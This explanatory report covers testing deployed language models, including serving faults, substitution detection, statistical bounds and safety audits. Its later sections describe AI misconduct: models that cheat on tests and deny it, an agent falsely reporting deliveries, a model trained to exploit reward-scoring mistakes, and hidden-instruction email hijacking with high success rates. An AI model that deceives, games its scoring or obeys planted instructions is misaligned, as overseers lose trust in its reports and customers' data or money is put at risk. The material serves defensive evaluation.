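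On 25 August a faulty configuration on one type of chip made the software occasionally assign high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Anthropic had rewritten the code that selects tokens and removed an old workaround that seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the chip's compiler, which sometimes dropped the most probable token. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, depending on how many requests were processed together, which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

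Anthropic's tests before release didn't catch the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A benchmark could have done little to reveal the first fault in its early weeks. In a test of 1,000 questions, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. If half of those answers had turned from right to wrong, the score would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points, less than its normal variation.

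Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests, checking for unexpected characters during deployment and running quality tests continuously on its live systems. Continuous testing is the most useful of these for other hosts to copy, because the traffic change that made the first fault serious came long after any release test. The retailer could send the same 50 questions through its public chat window every night and review any answers that changed.

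### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a set of tests to check whether other companies run its models correctly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, presents six of them.

| Test | What the served model has to do | Faults it should expose | Result on Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Accept the required settings and reject others | Software that ignores or overrides settings | Other services must pass before continuing |
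| OCRBench | Read text in images; takes five minutes | A broken image pipeline | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics with very long answers, 32 times over | Memory bugs and compression damage that short answers hide | 98.4 |
| ToolCall | Call tools when the official service does, in a valid format | Missing, needless or malformed calls | Serves as the standard |
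| SWE-bench | Repair software in many steps | Faults that build up over a long task | Not stated; test not released |

The parameter check needs only 11 short requests per configuration, according to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, which documents a testing program that includes the check. One request leaves all the settings unchanged, five set a setting to its correct value, and five use a wrong value. The service should accept the first six and reject the rest with a specific error. If it accepts a wrong temperature instead, customers may get worse answers without knowing why.

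The tool test, which Moonshot published earlier, compares a service's decisions with those of the official one. Suppose the official service calls a tool in 100 conversations. Another service calls one in 90, and 75 of these are among the 100. Its precision is 75/90, or 83%, and its recall is 75/100, or 75%. The test combines the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 79%

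Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that when the official service ran K2 Thinking repeatedly, it scored only about 76% against its own earlier answers, because the model's choices are partly random. The passing score for other services is therefore 73%. With this much random variation, the test can detect a badly broken installation but not a slightly worse one. It also doesn't check whether a call was sensible. If the retailer's agent refunded the wrong order with a correctly formatted call, both the F1 score and the format check would count the call as a success.

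The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A cloud company can manage that, but it is a lot for a small company, which could run only the parameter check and the tool test. A host with a different model needs that model's developer to publish similar tests. OpenAI, for example, provides a compatibility test for gpt-oss.

### Differences between providers

Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025 for one version of Kimi K2 show that the quality of tool calling can depend heavily on the provider. Several outside services formatted every tool call correctly, but six other installations, including the standard versions of vLLM and another popular program, got the format wrong in 24% to 28% of calls. Groq formatted every call correctly, but its F1 score was 69.5%, below the 80% Moonshot accepts for this version. Nebius made about half as many calls as the official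 service. Moonshot competes with these companies and uses its own service as the standard, though it has published half of the test set so others can repeat the comparison.

An independent comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis found similar gaps. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the firm's results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME mathematics competition. The typical score was 93.3% at most providers, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for more thorough reasoning. Within days of updating the software, Azure also scored 93.3%.

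The Azure case is encouraging because a public test led to a quick repair. But customers could not have discovered the fault just from knowing that Azure offered gpt-oss-120b, even if they also knew the precision of its weights.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the reference answers 90% of questions correctly and the served model 87%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the retailer can divide it by its standard error. With n separate questions for each model and an average score of p = 0.885:

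z = (0.90 − 0.87) / √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions per model, z is about 2.1, slightly above the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance alone would seldom produce such a gap. With 200 per model, z is about 0.9, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A retailer that reported "no significant difference" after testing 200 questions would have learned very little. Even 1,000 questions is rather few, because a true loss of 3 points would exceed the threshold only a little more than half the time. Detecting that loss four times out of five takes about 1,800 questions per model.

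Asking both models the same questions is more efficient. The retailer then counts only the answers that changed. If 50 of 1,000 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the gap is still 3 points, but

z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6

Counting the changed answers also catches differences that don't show up in an average score. Some answers change by chance, so the retailer should run the reference model twice and count how many differ even though the model is the same.

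### When the host sees only an API

A host that buys access by API has to work out from the answers whether it is getting the model it pays for. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, an older version or a more compressed copy. It may also switch models without meaning to cheat, for instance by redirecting requests when its servers are busy.

Hosted models differ from the originals often enough to worry about. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original weights. The worst cases come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three of the 17 resellers that the researchers had found in the code of 187 academic papers. Of the 24 supposed versions of well-known models that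 the three offered, 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% when they bought it from the resellers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the available detection methods, mostly on the hard case in which a provider serves a compressed copy of the model.

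| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy on compressed copies, the same as guessing; earlier work had reached 98% between different models |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family and developer, rarely its size or precision; hidden instructions can make it lie |
| Compare the statistics of many answers | Weak for small models; for large ones it fails if the provider substitutes only 20% of answers |
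| Run benchmarks | Compressed copies mostly score almost the same; a provider can recognise the questions and answer them with the real model |
| Compare answers word for word at temperature 0 | No exact match in 100 queries, even from services assumed honest |
| Compare the probabilities of tokens | The best software method, but 4 of 11 providers didn't disclose them, and they vary with hardware and software |
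| Have the hardware certify what it runs | The strongest guarantee, if the provider offers it |

Earlier researchers concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined cheat, but later work has made progress. Word-for-word comparison fails because one different token changes all the text after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by feeding the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checking, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen next given the provider's text so far. A small rounding difference then affects one token instead of the rest of the answer. If both sides also use the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens match for an honest provider, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. At temperature 0 no seed is needed, so anyone with the open weights can already use the method.

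Many providers don't let customers control these settings. For them, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only the returned text. A local copy of the claimed model scores how surprising each answer is:

surprise score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together. The test therefore first finds the temperature that centres them on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if more than five to eight of 200 answers do so, depending on the set-up. A provider that substitutes another model 10% of the time would return about 20 answers from that model. The test detected substitution at this rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, for less than $0.16 in API fees. Across 26 services presumed honest, it wrongly raised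 an alarm in at most 6.9% of trials. But when the answers were long, it almost never detected one closely related model, the previous version of the same model on the developer's own platform. On short answers, it also failed to flag services that openly used 4-bit weights.

Added instructions are a frequent cause of false accusations, because many providers put their own text before the customer's. To avoid this, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ignore the text and record which of several equivalent tools a model picks, such as one of three calendars. Their test told apart all 630 pairs of different models. When they added hidden instructions to an unchanged model, the test raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two tests based on text. The test suits a host like the retailer, whose agent already depends on tools.

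A positive result from any of these tests means that the service differs from the reference, but the reason may be innocent. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that routine operations can change what a model's name refers to while the provider still believes it is serving the same model. The retailer should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone. In the meantime, it should repeat its own tests, because its customers get the changed answers whatever the cause.

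Hardware certification, usually called attestation, checks the loaded files rather than the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a sealed area of the processor, which measures the software and weights and signs the result. The host compares these measurements with published ones. When Cai and colleagues tried it with a small Llama model, the processor produced 15% fewer tokens per second for a single request but only 3% fewer with 64 at once, which is closer to how commercial services operate. The host has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to publish the correct measurements. Attestation also doesn't measure quality, so it would have certified the vLLM installation that lost most of its tool calls, as long as the files were the expected ones.

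### Which tests to repeat after a change

A host should repeat every test whose result the change could have altered, and do so on the version that users will reach. For the retailer, that works out roughly as follows:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model or new fine-tuning | All of them, including refusals, open questions for misalignment, accuracy and tool use |
| New compression method or precision | Accuracy on the same questions as before, hard tasks with long answers, refusals, tool calls |
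| New chat template or tokenizer | The exact text sent to the model, tool calls, refusals, a sample of ordinary questions |
| New serving software or sampling settings | Parameter check, comparison with the reference, long answers, tool calls, a sample of refusals |
| New hardware or a new way of distributing traffic | Comparison with the reference on every group of servers, under normal load |
| New API provider | Identity test, accuracy, refusals, tool calls |
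| New tool or new standing instructions | Tests of the whole agent, including attempts to manipulate it |
| No known change | A small fixed set every night; for an API, also an identity test every month |

If the retailer fine-tunes, compresses and installs a model in the same week, it can run the full test set once, on the finished system, and test the earlier versions only if something looks wrong. After a minor software update, it can start with a few hundred questions and run the rest if more answers flip than did between two runs of the reference. These questions must include harmful requests and tool calls, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests or start inventing tools even when its accuracy hasn't dropped.

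## Testing the model's behaviour before release

A served model can match its developer's original in every comparison and still be unsuitable for the retailer's shop. The original may never have been good at telling a complaint from a question about a new kettle, and its developer has never seen the shop's refund rules. To find out whether the model is good enough, the retailer has to start from the job it wants the model to do.

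In an August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the US standards agency NIST recommends four stages for turning an organisation's own objectives into a customised set of tests. The draft doesn't list tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), a compliance adviser writing for Corporate Compliance Insights, approves of this approach because completing a checklist isn't the same as understanding the results. The drawback is that a small firm has to work out for itself what to test.

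### From the intended use to a test plan

The retailer can begin by writing down what the agent will do, for whom and with which tools, and then ask its complaints staff what could go wrong at each point. It should note how serious each harm is and whether anyone can undo it, since this determines how rare the harm has to be.

Past conversations are the best source of ordinary test cases because they contain the spelling, languages and odd questions of real customers. The retailer should draw them at random, because staff who pick "typical" conversations will leave out the strange ones. It must also exclude conversations it used for fine-tuning, since the model may have partly memorised them. Somebody has to write the test cases for rare harms.

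| Harm | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about orders, returns and products | 1,000 past questions | At most 2 points below the current model |
| Refunds that break the shop's rules | 475 complaints | At most one |
| One customer's data sent to another | 3,000 requests | None |
| Help with fraud or other misuse | 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look similar | At least 95% of the harmful ones refused and 95% of the others answered |
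| Obeying instructions hidden in emails | 20 attacks, 25 attempts each | No money or data sent |
| Wrong or repeated tool calls | 300 tasks, five runs each | All five runs correct in at least 90% of tasks |

The host should set the pass mark according to how much damage it can accept. For example, if a shop handles 200 refund requests a day and can accept two wrong refunds a day, its agent may get at most 1% wrong. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates each model's expected incidents under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also includes failures to refuse and gibberish. The shop has to decide before testing whether a refund of the right amount with a rude message is a failure.

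The host should also set the pass marks before the first test. A team that has worked on an agent for three months and then sees four wrong refunds will find reasons to accept them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering the harms, the sampling method and the decision rule in advance. Keeping some cases hidden until the final test also helps. Programmers will adjust the agent's instructions until it passes the cases they can see, and passing those cases is then weak evidence that it will handle new ones.

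The current model should answer the same test questions as its replacement so that the retailer can compare their error rates. A new agent with a 2% error rate is an improvement if the present agent's rate is 4%, even though 2% may look alarming by itself. But a relative pass mark isn't enough on its own, because if each new model is allowed to be 2 points worse than the last, the error rate can rise by 10 points over five replacements. The comparison also becomes impractical for rare harms. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

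All of these tests have to run on the exact configuration customers will get, including the compressed weights, standing instructions, filters and tools. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI tested it without the prompt its developer recommends.

### Accuracy and tool errors

Staff can write the correct answers to questions about products and returns, but two people should first answer 100 of the questions independently. If they disagree on eight, the shop's rules are unclear, and a model that scores 93% may be no better than one that scores 91%.

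An agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. The agent can write "Your refund is on its way" whether it refunded the right order, the wrong one or none. The retailer should therefore test the agent on a copy of its order database, with a mail server that delivers nothing, and then use a program to compare the database with the expected result. This catches wrong amounts, double payments and refunds that the agent reported but never made.

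Some test cases should make the tools fail. For example, the refund tool could make the payment and then report a timeout. An agent that retries without checking whether the first payment went through will pay the customer twice.

Repeating each task is worthwhile because an agent may not act the same way every time. An agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time will get five runs in a row right only 59% of the time. The test environment can also affect the results. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to evaluations hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, mostly leaves agents to other documents, partly because the sandbox's design and the program that connects the model to its tools need separate attention.

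### Hijacking through documents

A customer's email could contain an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to send the last ten customers' addresses to an outside account. To test for this, the retailer hides such an instruction in an email, gives the agent an ordinary task that involves reading it, such as summarising the day's complaints, and checks whether the agent follows the instruction. AgentDojo, a public test framework from the university ETH Zurich, works this way.

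In January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the agent's tasks and holding back others for the final measurement. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't written for.

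That model is long out of date, but developers can still train their models against any published attack. A test that uses only published attacks may therefore measure how well the developer prepared for them.

CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Apparently the attacks failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded after a few more tries in others. Trying each attack only once is not a strict enough test of the retailer's agent, because an attacker can keep sending the same email.

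The 57% average also combined very different actions, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Stealing and deleting the user's files succeeded less often than most, but would matter far more to the retailer. The retailer should report the success rate for each action separately.

Small hosts can test their models with attacks that others have developed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses the public contest in which people hijacked all 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A retailer with a weaker model should therefore look for attacks that have succeeded against a more resistant one. It also shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer, since resistance did not consistently rise with capability.

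### The assessment of GLM-5.2

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the open weights much as a host would, on its own servers and with the developer's recommended settings. It reproduced two scores, one from a science test and one from a mathematics competition, to rule out set-up errors. CAISI warns that another company's API might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

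For the hijacking test, the agent worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI combined four malicious goals with three places to hide the attack. For each combination, it tried 31 public attacks on a development set, then measured the most successful one on separate test cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, in five separate runs that covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The American models had their developers' additional filters switched on, while CAISI added none to GLM-5.2, so the gap isn't due only to the models themselves. But a retailer that hosts GLM-5.2 itself also gets it without filters, so the comparison is the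 right one for that retailer.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in one misuse test but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack in another, and these results seem to contradict each other. The first test had 30 requests, and the model still refused most of them inside the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In the second test, the model worked as an agent on tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark that supplies a vulnerable version of the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. It had up to 300 messages to turn the vulnerability into a working attack.

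GLM-5.2 looked cautious in the first test but seemed to have no safeguards against hacking in the second. CAISI's explanation is that the second set of tasks did not sound malicious. But the two sets also differed in length and tool use, so the assessment can't show which difference mattered. Ten tasks are also very few, and even if they were independent, ten compliant runs would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 26%. Still, the same thing happened later that month with another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks either, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

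A host should test each kind of misuse in several forms. A retailer's agent, for example, may refuse to "write a fake invoice" but agree to send 40 polite payment reminders for orders that don't exist. The retailer could present the same task as a blunt question, a colleague's routine request, and one step in a longer job with tools.

CAISI treats its results as showing only the minimum risk of misuse, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. The retailer's customers can't change the model's weights, so the prompt tests are a better guide to what they could do.

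### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent completes 300 refund cases without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 5% is the chance that a model with a failure rate at the upper bound would pass by luck.

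| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The number of test runs needed rises quickly for rare harms. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without an error.

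Requiring a perfect result can also reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail at least once in 300 runs about 26% of the time. If the retailer allows one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, so it needs 475 runs to keep the bound at 1%. The good agent then passes 92% of the time. The retailer's plan therefore allows one wrong refund in 475 cases. If the agent fails the test, the retailer must not keep drawing new cases until it passes, because each new draw gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck.

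Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, asks how far a clean result should change a host's mind. Suppose a harm occurs in either 1% or 0.5% of requests. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the harm instead occurs in either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 requests, the same clean run is only 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is almost no evidence. A single failure would then be about 26 times as informative as the clean run.

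The retailer can then choose the size of the test according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose it considers both rates equally likely beforehand and thinks releasing a bad agent would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one. A clean result must then be 100 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% this way takes 915 runs, but distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from half that rate takes 92,097. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few to show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000.

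The retailer's 3,000 privacy cases can show that the agent leaks data less than once in 1,000 requests, which is still too often for a busy shop. Testing ten times as many cases would help, but it would be cheaper and safer to give the agent access only to the records of the customer it is talking to.

### What breaks the bound

The rule of three applies only if the test cases resemble real requests. If 3% of customers write in Welsh and the test contains no Welsh, the agent could fail every Welsh customer and still show no failures in the test. Random sampling helps only a little. A sample of 300 would include about nine Welsh requests, and even if the agent handled all nine without a failure, its failure rate for that group could still be 28%. The retailer should test extra Welsh cases and report them separately.

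Public test sets can differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real questions. The comparison doesn't measure how closely the test prompts resemble actual attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

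Trials also have to be independent, and paraphrases of one case are not. A common correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of paraphrases in each group and ρ measures how similarly the agent does on them. If the retailer makes 300 cases by writing 30 complaints in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1, it has the equivalent of about 158 independent cases. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all ten versions always succeed or fail together, the retailer really has 30 cases and a bound of about 10%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises modelling the dependence directly when it is large.

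An expert who spends a day attacking the agent and learns from every reply has completed one trial, even if they send 100 messages. To repeat the trial, someone else has to start from the beginning.

Grader error is easier to overlook. If the person or program that marks the answers notices only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If a grader misses half of all wrong refunds, an upper bound of 1% on their rate becomes 2%. A grader can also flag good answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, and the grader catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the good ones. It then reports 288 failures, of which 198 are good answers. The retailer's estimate of the failure rate would be nearly three times the true rate, and it might reject a good agent. People should therefore check the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. If the grader is itself a language model,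 it should come from a different developer, since Kim and colleagues found that models tend to miss mistakes they would make themselves.

Kaur's best practical suggestion is to run the test on a model known to have the flaw. The retailer can make such a model in minutes by instructing a copy of its agent to grant every refund. If the test flags few of that copy's refunds, a clean result for the real agent is weak evidence that it lacks the flaw. Laboratories often have models with known flaws, but according to Kaur, almost none report how often their tests detect them.

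The bound is least reliable against attackers, because they don't choose their words at random. If one phrasing in 10,000 hijacks the agent, 300 random attempts will miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it. Hijacking results are therefore more informative when they include how much effort an attack took, as CAISI's did when it counted the rounds its automated system needed. Random tests can miss a planted trigger in the same way, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

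### What hospitals found when they tested locally

Hospitals have used purchased prediction models for years, so they provide the best evidence on whether local testing is worthwhile. The best-known case is a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model, which came from Epic, a company that sells patient-record software.

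*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The chance that a patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than one who didn't was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first measure, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). That review combined three outside studies and got 0.65.

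Part of the gap came from how the correct answers were defined. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A shop that tests its agent against past refund decisions could have the same problem, because staff may not always have given customers what they were owed.

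Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently for comparison. The new version did better at all four, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, even though all four systems had already retrained the model on their own patients. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

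The model gives no reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers calculated these scores without the patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

A model's measured performance also depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates a sepsis model that issues a new score every 15 minutes. It reports performance of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. When they counted every prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Staff have to deal with the alerts, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

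More hospitals now test such models on local data. ASTP/ONC, the US government's office for health technology, reports a 2024 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). Among hospitals that used predictive models, 71% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on local data, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had tested most or all for bias, up from 44%. Hospitals could count data from their wider health system as local, so some may never have tested a model on their own patients. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and only about half of the hospitals asked took part.

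The improvement did not extend to independent hospitals. The share of them that had tested most or all of their models for accuracy fell from 44% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, while the share among hospitals that belong to a larger system rose from 66% to 76%. Hospitals also tested billing tools less than tools that predict a patient's risk. Researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* suspect that hospitals wrongly consider administrative tools less risky. A host could easily make the same mistake about a customer service agent.

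Local testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. The researchers also didn't measure whether better predictions saved lives. Sepsis models produce a single number and are much simpler than language models. That makes the comparison more worrying, because a host has far more to check in an agent that writes emails and pays refunds.

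### What a small host can afford

Running tests costs little compared with marking them by hand. If each refund case uses 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost €1, 30,000 runs cost €150. Marking them by hand, at two minutes each, takes 1,000 hours. A program that checks the order database can do it for almost nothing, so a small host should design as many cases as possible whose outcome a program can verify. Writing 30,000 independent cases would still be unrealistic.

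Published evaluations can replace some of this work. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. A company with two programmers can use the results of CAISI's search for tailored attacks to choose between models, even though it couldn't repeat the search itself.

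Developers' own scores deserve more caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on a public set of science questions (91.4% against 90.9%), but far lower on a private programming test that no developer could have trained on (41.7% against 60.7%). The two tests cover different subjects, so prior exposure to the public questions may explain only some of the difference. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), though its first tasks involve only image analysis.

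No published evaluation covers the shop's own refund rules, customers or tools. A small retailer could reasonably rely on other people's tests for general misuse and resistance to hijacking, and spend a week testing the agent on 300 past questions, its refund rules, a few tool failures and a dozen borrowed attacks. Shops that buy their agent from the same supplier could share the work, as hospitals in a larger system can. The supplier would test the common parts once, and each shop would add the cases that only its own staff could write.

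## Testing for misalignment when the model may recognise a test

Refund tests show whether the agent can apply the shop's rules, but not whether it will do so when breaking one would be easier. Suppose the retailer asks its agent to confirm that 20 parcels have arrived, and the courier's tracking tool fails for three of them. An honest agent would report 17 deliveries and say it couldn't check the other three parcels, while a misaligned agent with the same skills might report that all 20 had arrived.

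To find out whether a model can do something, a tester asks for it plainly and helps the model, and a few successes are enough to show that it can. But a tester who wants to know whether a model tends to deceive can't ask it to, so the scenario has to offer an ordinary task, a chance to deceive, cheat or exceed instructions, and an honest alternative. If the agent in the example had no way to report a failed lookup, a wrong answer would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

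The model also has to believe the scenario is real. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it assumes nothing is at stake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

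Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### An automated audit step by step

Developers now leave much of this testing to other models. When it released its audit tool Petri in October 2025, Anthropic explained that people can't test the full range of possible behaviours by hand. Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. Anyone can download it. An audit runs as follows:

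1. A person writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. The retailer's might specify a manager in a hurry, 20 parcels and a tracking tool that fails for three of them.
2. A model called the auditor turns this into a full scenario. It writes the standing instructions, plays the manager and invents the tools and their replies.
3. The auditor talks to the tested model over several turns. It can also return to an earlier point and try another approach, as the overview page *Petri* explains.
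4. A separate check reads each of the auditor's messages before the tested model receives it, and requests a rewrite if the message seems implausible.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on traits such as deceiving the user or taking drastic steps that nobody requested.
6. A person reads the worst transcripts and decides whether the judge was right.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced the realism check. Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. These scores are far from independent, because the judges read the same transcripts and both auditors started from the same situations. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on how many scenarios invite the behaviour.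 A deception score of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that the model deceives 5% of its users.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to the non-profit evaluator Meridian Labs. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the new version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the tested model so researchers can adjust each independently.

### Audits of models with a hidden aim

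Kaur's advice to try a test on a model known to have the flaw also applies to audits. Researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and hand it to auditors who don't know what the aim is.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers taught a model about mistakes in the programs that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. The model then did whatever it believed those programs would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated it. The three with access to the weights and training data found its hidden objective by examining the model's internal activity, provoking revealing answers or searching the data. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

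Only one team was limited to API access, and the teams also differed in skill, so the result does not prove that API access is inadequate. The training data contained documents describing the scoring programs' mistakes, which the auditors could use as evidence. If a model acquired an aim by accident, its training data might contain no such evidence. The retailer's level of access is between those of the teams, because it has the weights of its open model but probably not the training data.

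Automated auditors did worse at first. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single automated investigation found the same model's aim 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

One model is a narrow basis for judging a method, however, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalties. According to the researchers' own summary of *AuditBench* (2026), the models don't confess to these behaviours when asked. An automated investigator then audited the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that need only the model's text, especially those in which another model writes many varied prompts. Some tools for reading a model's internals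 worked well alone but helped the investigator little.
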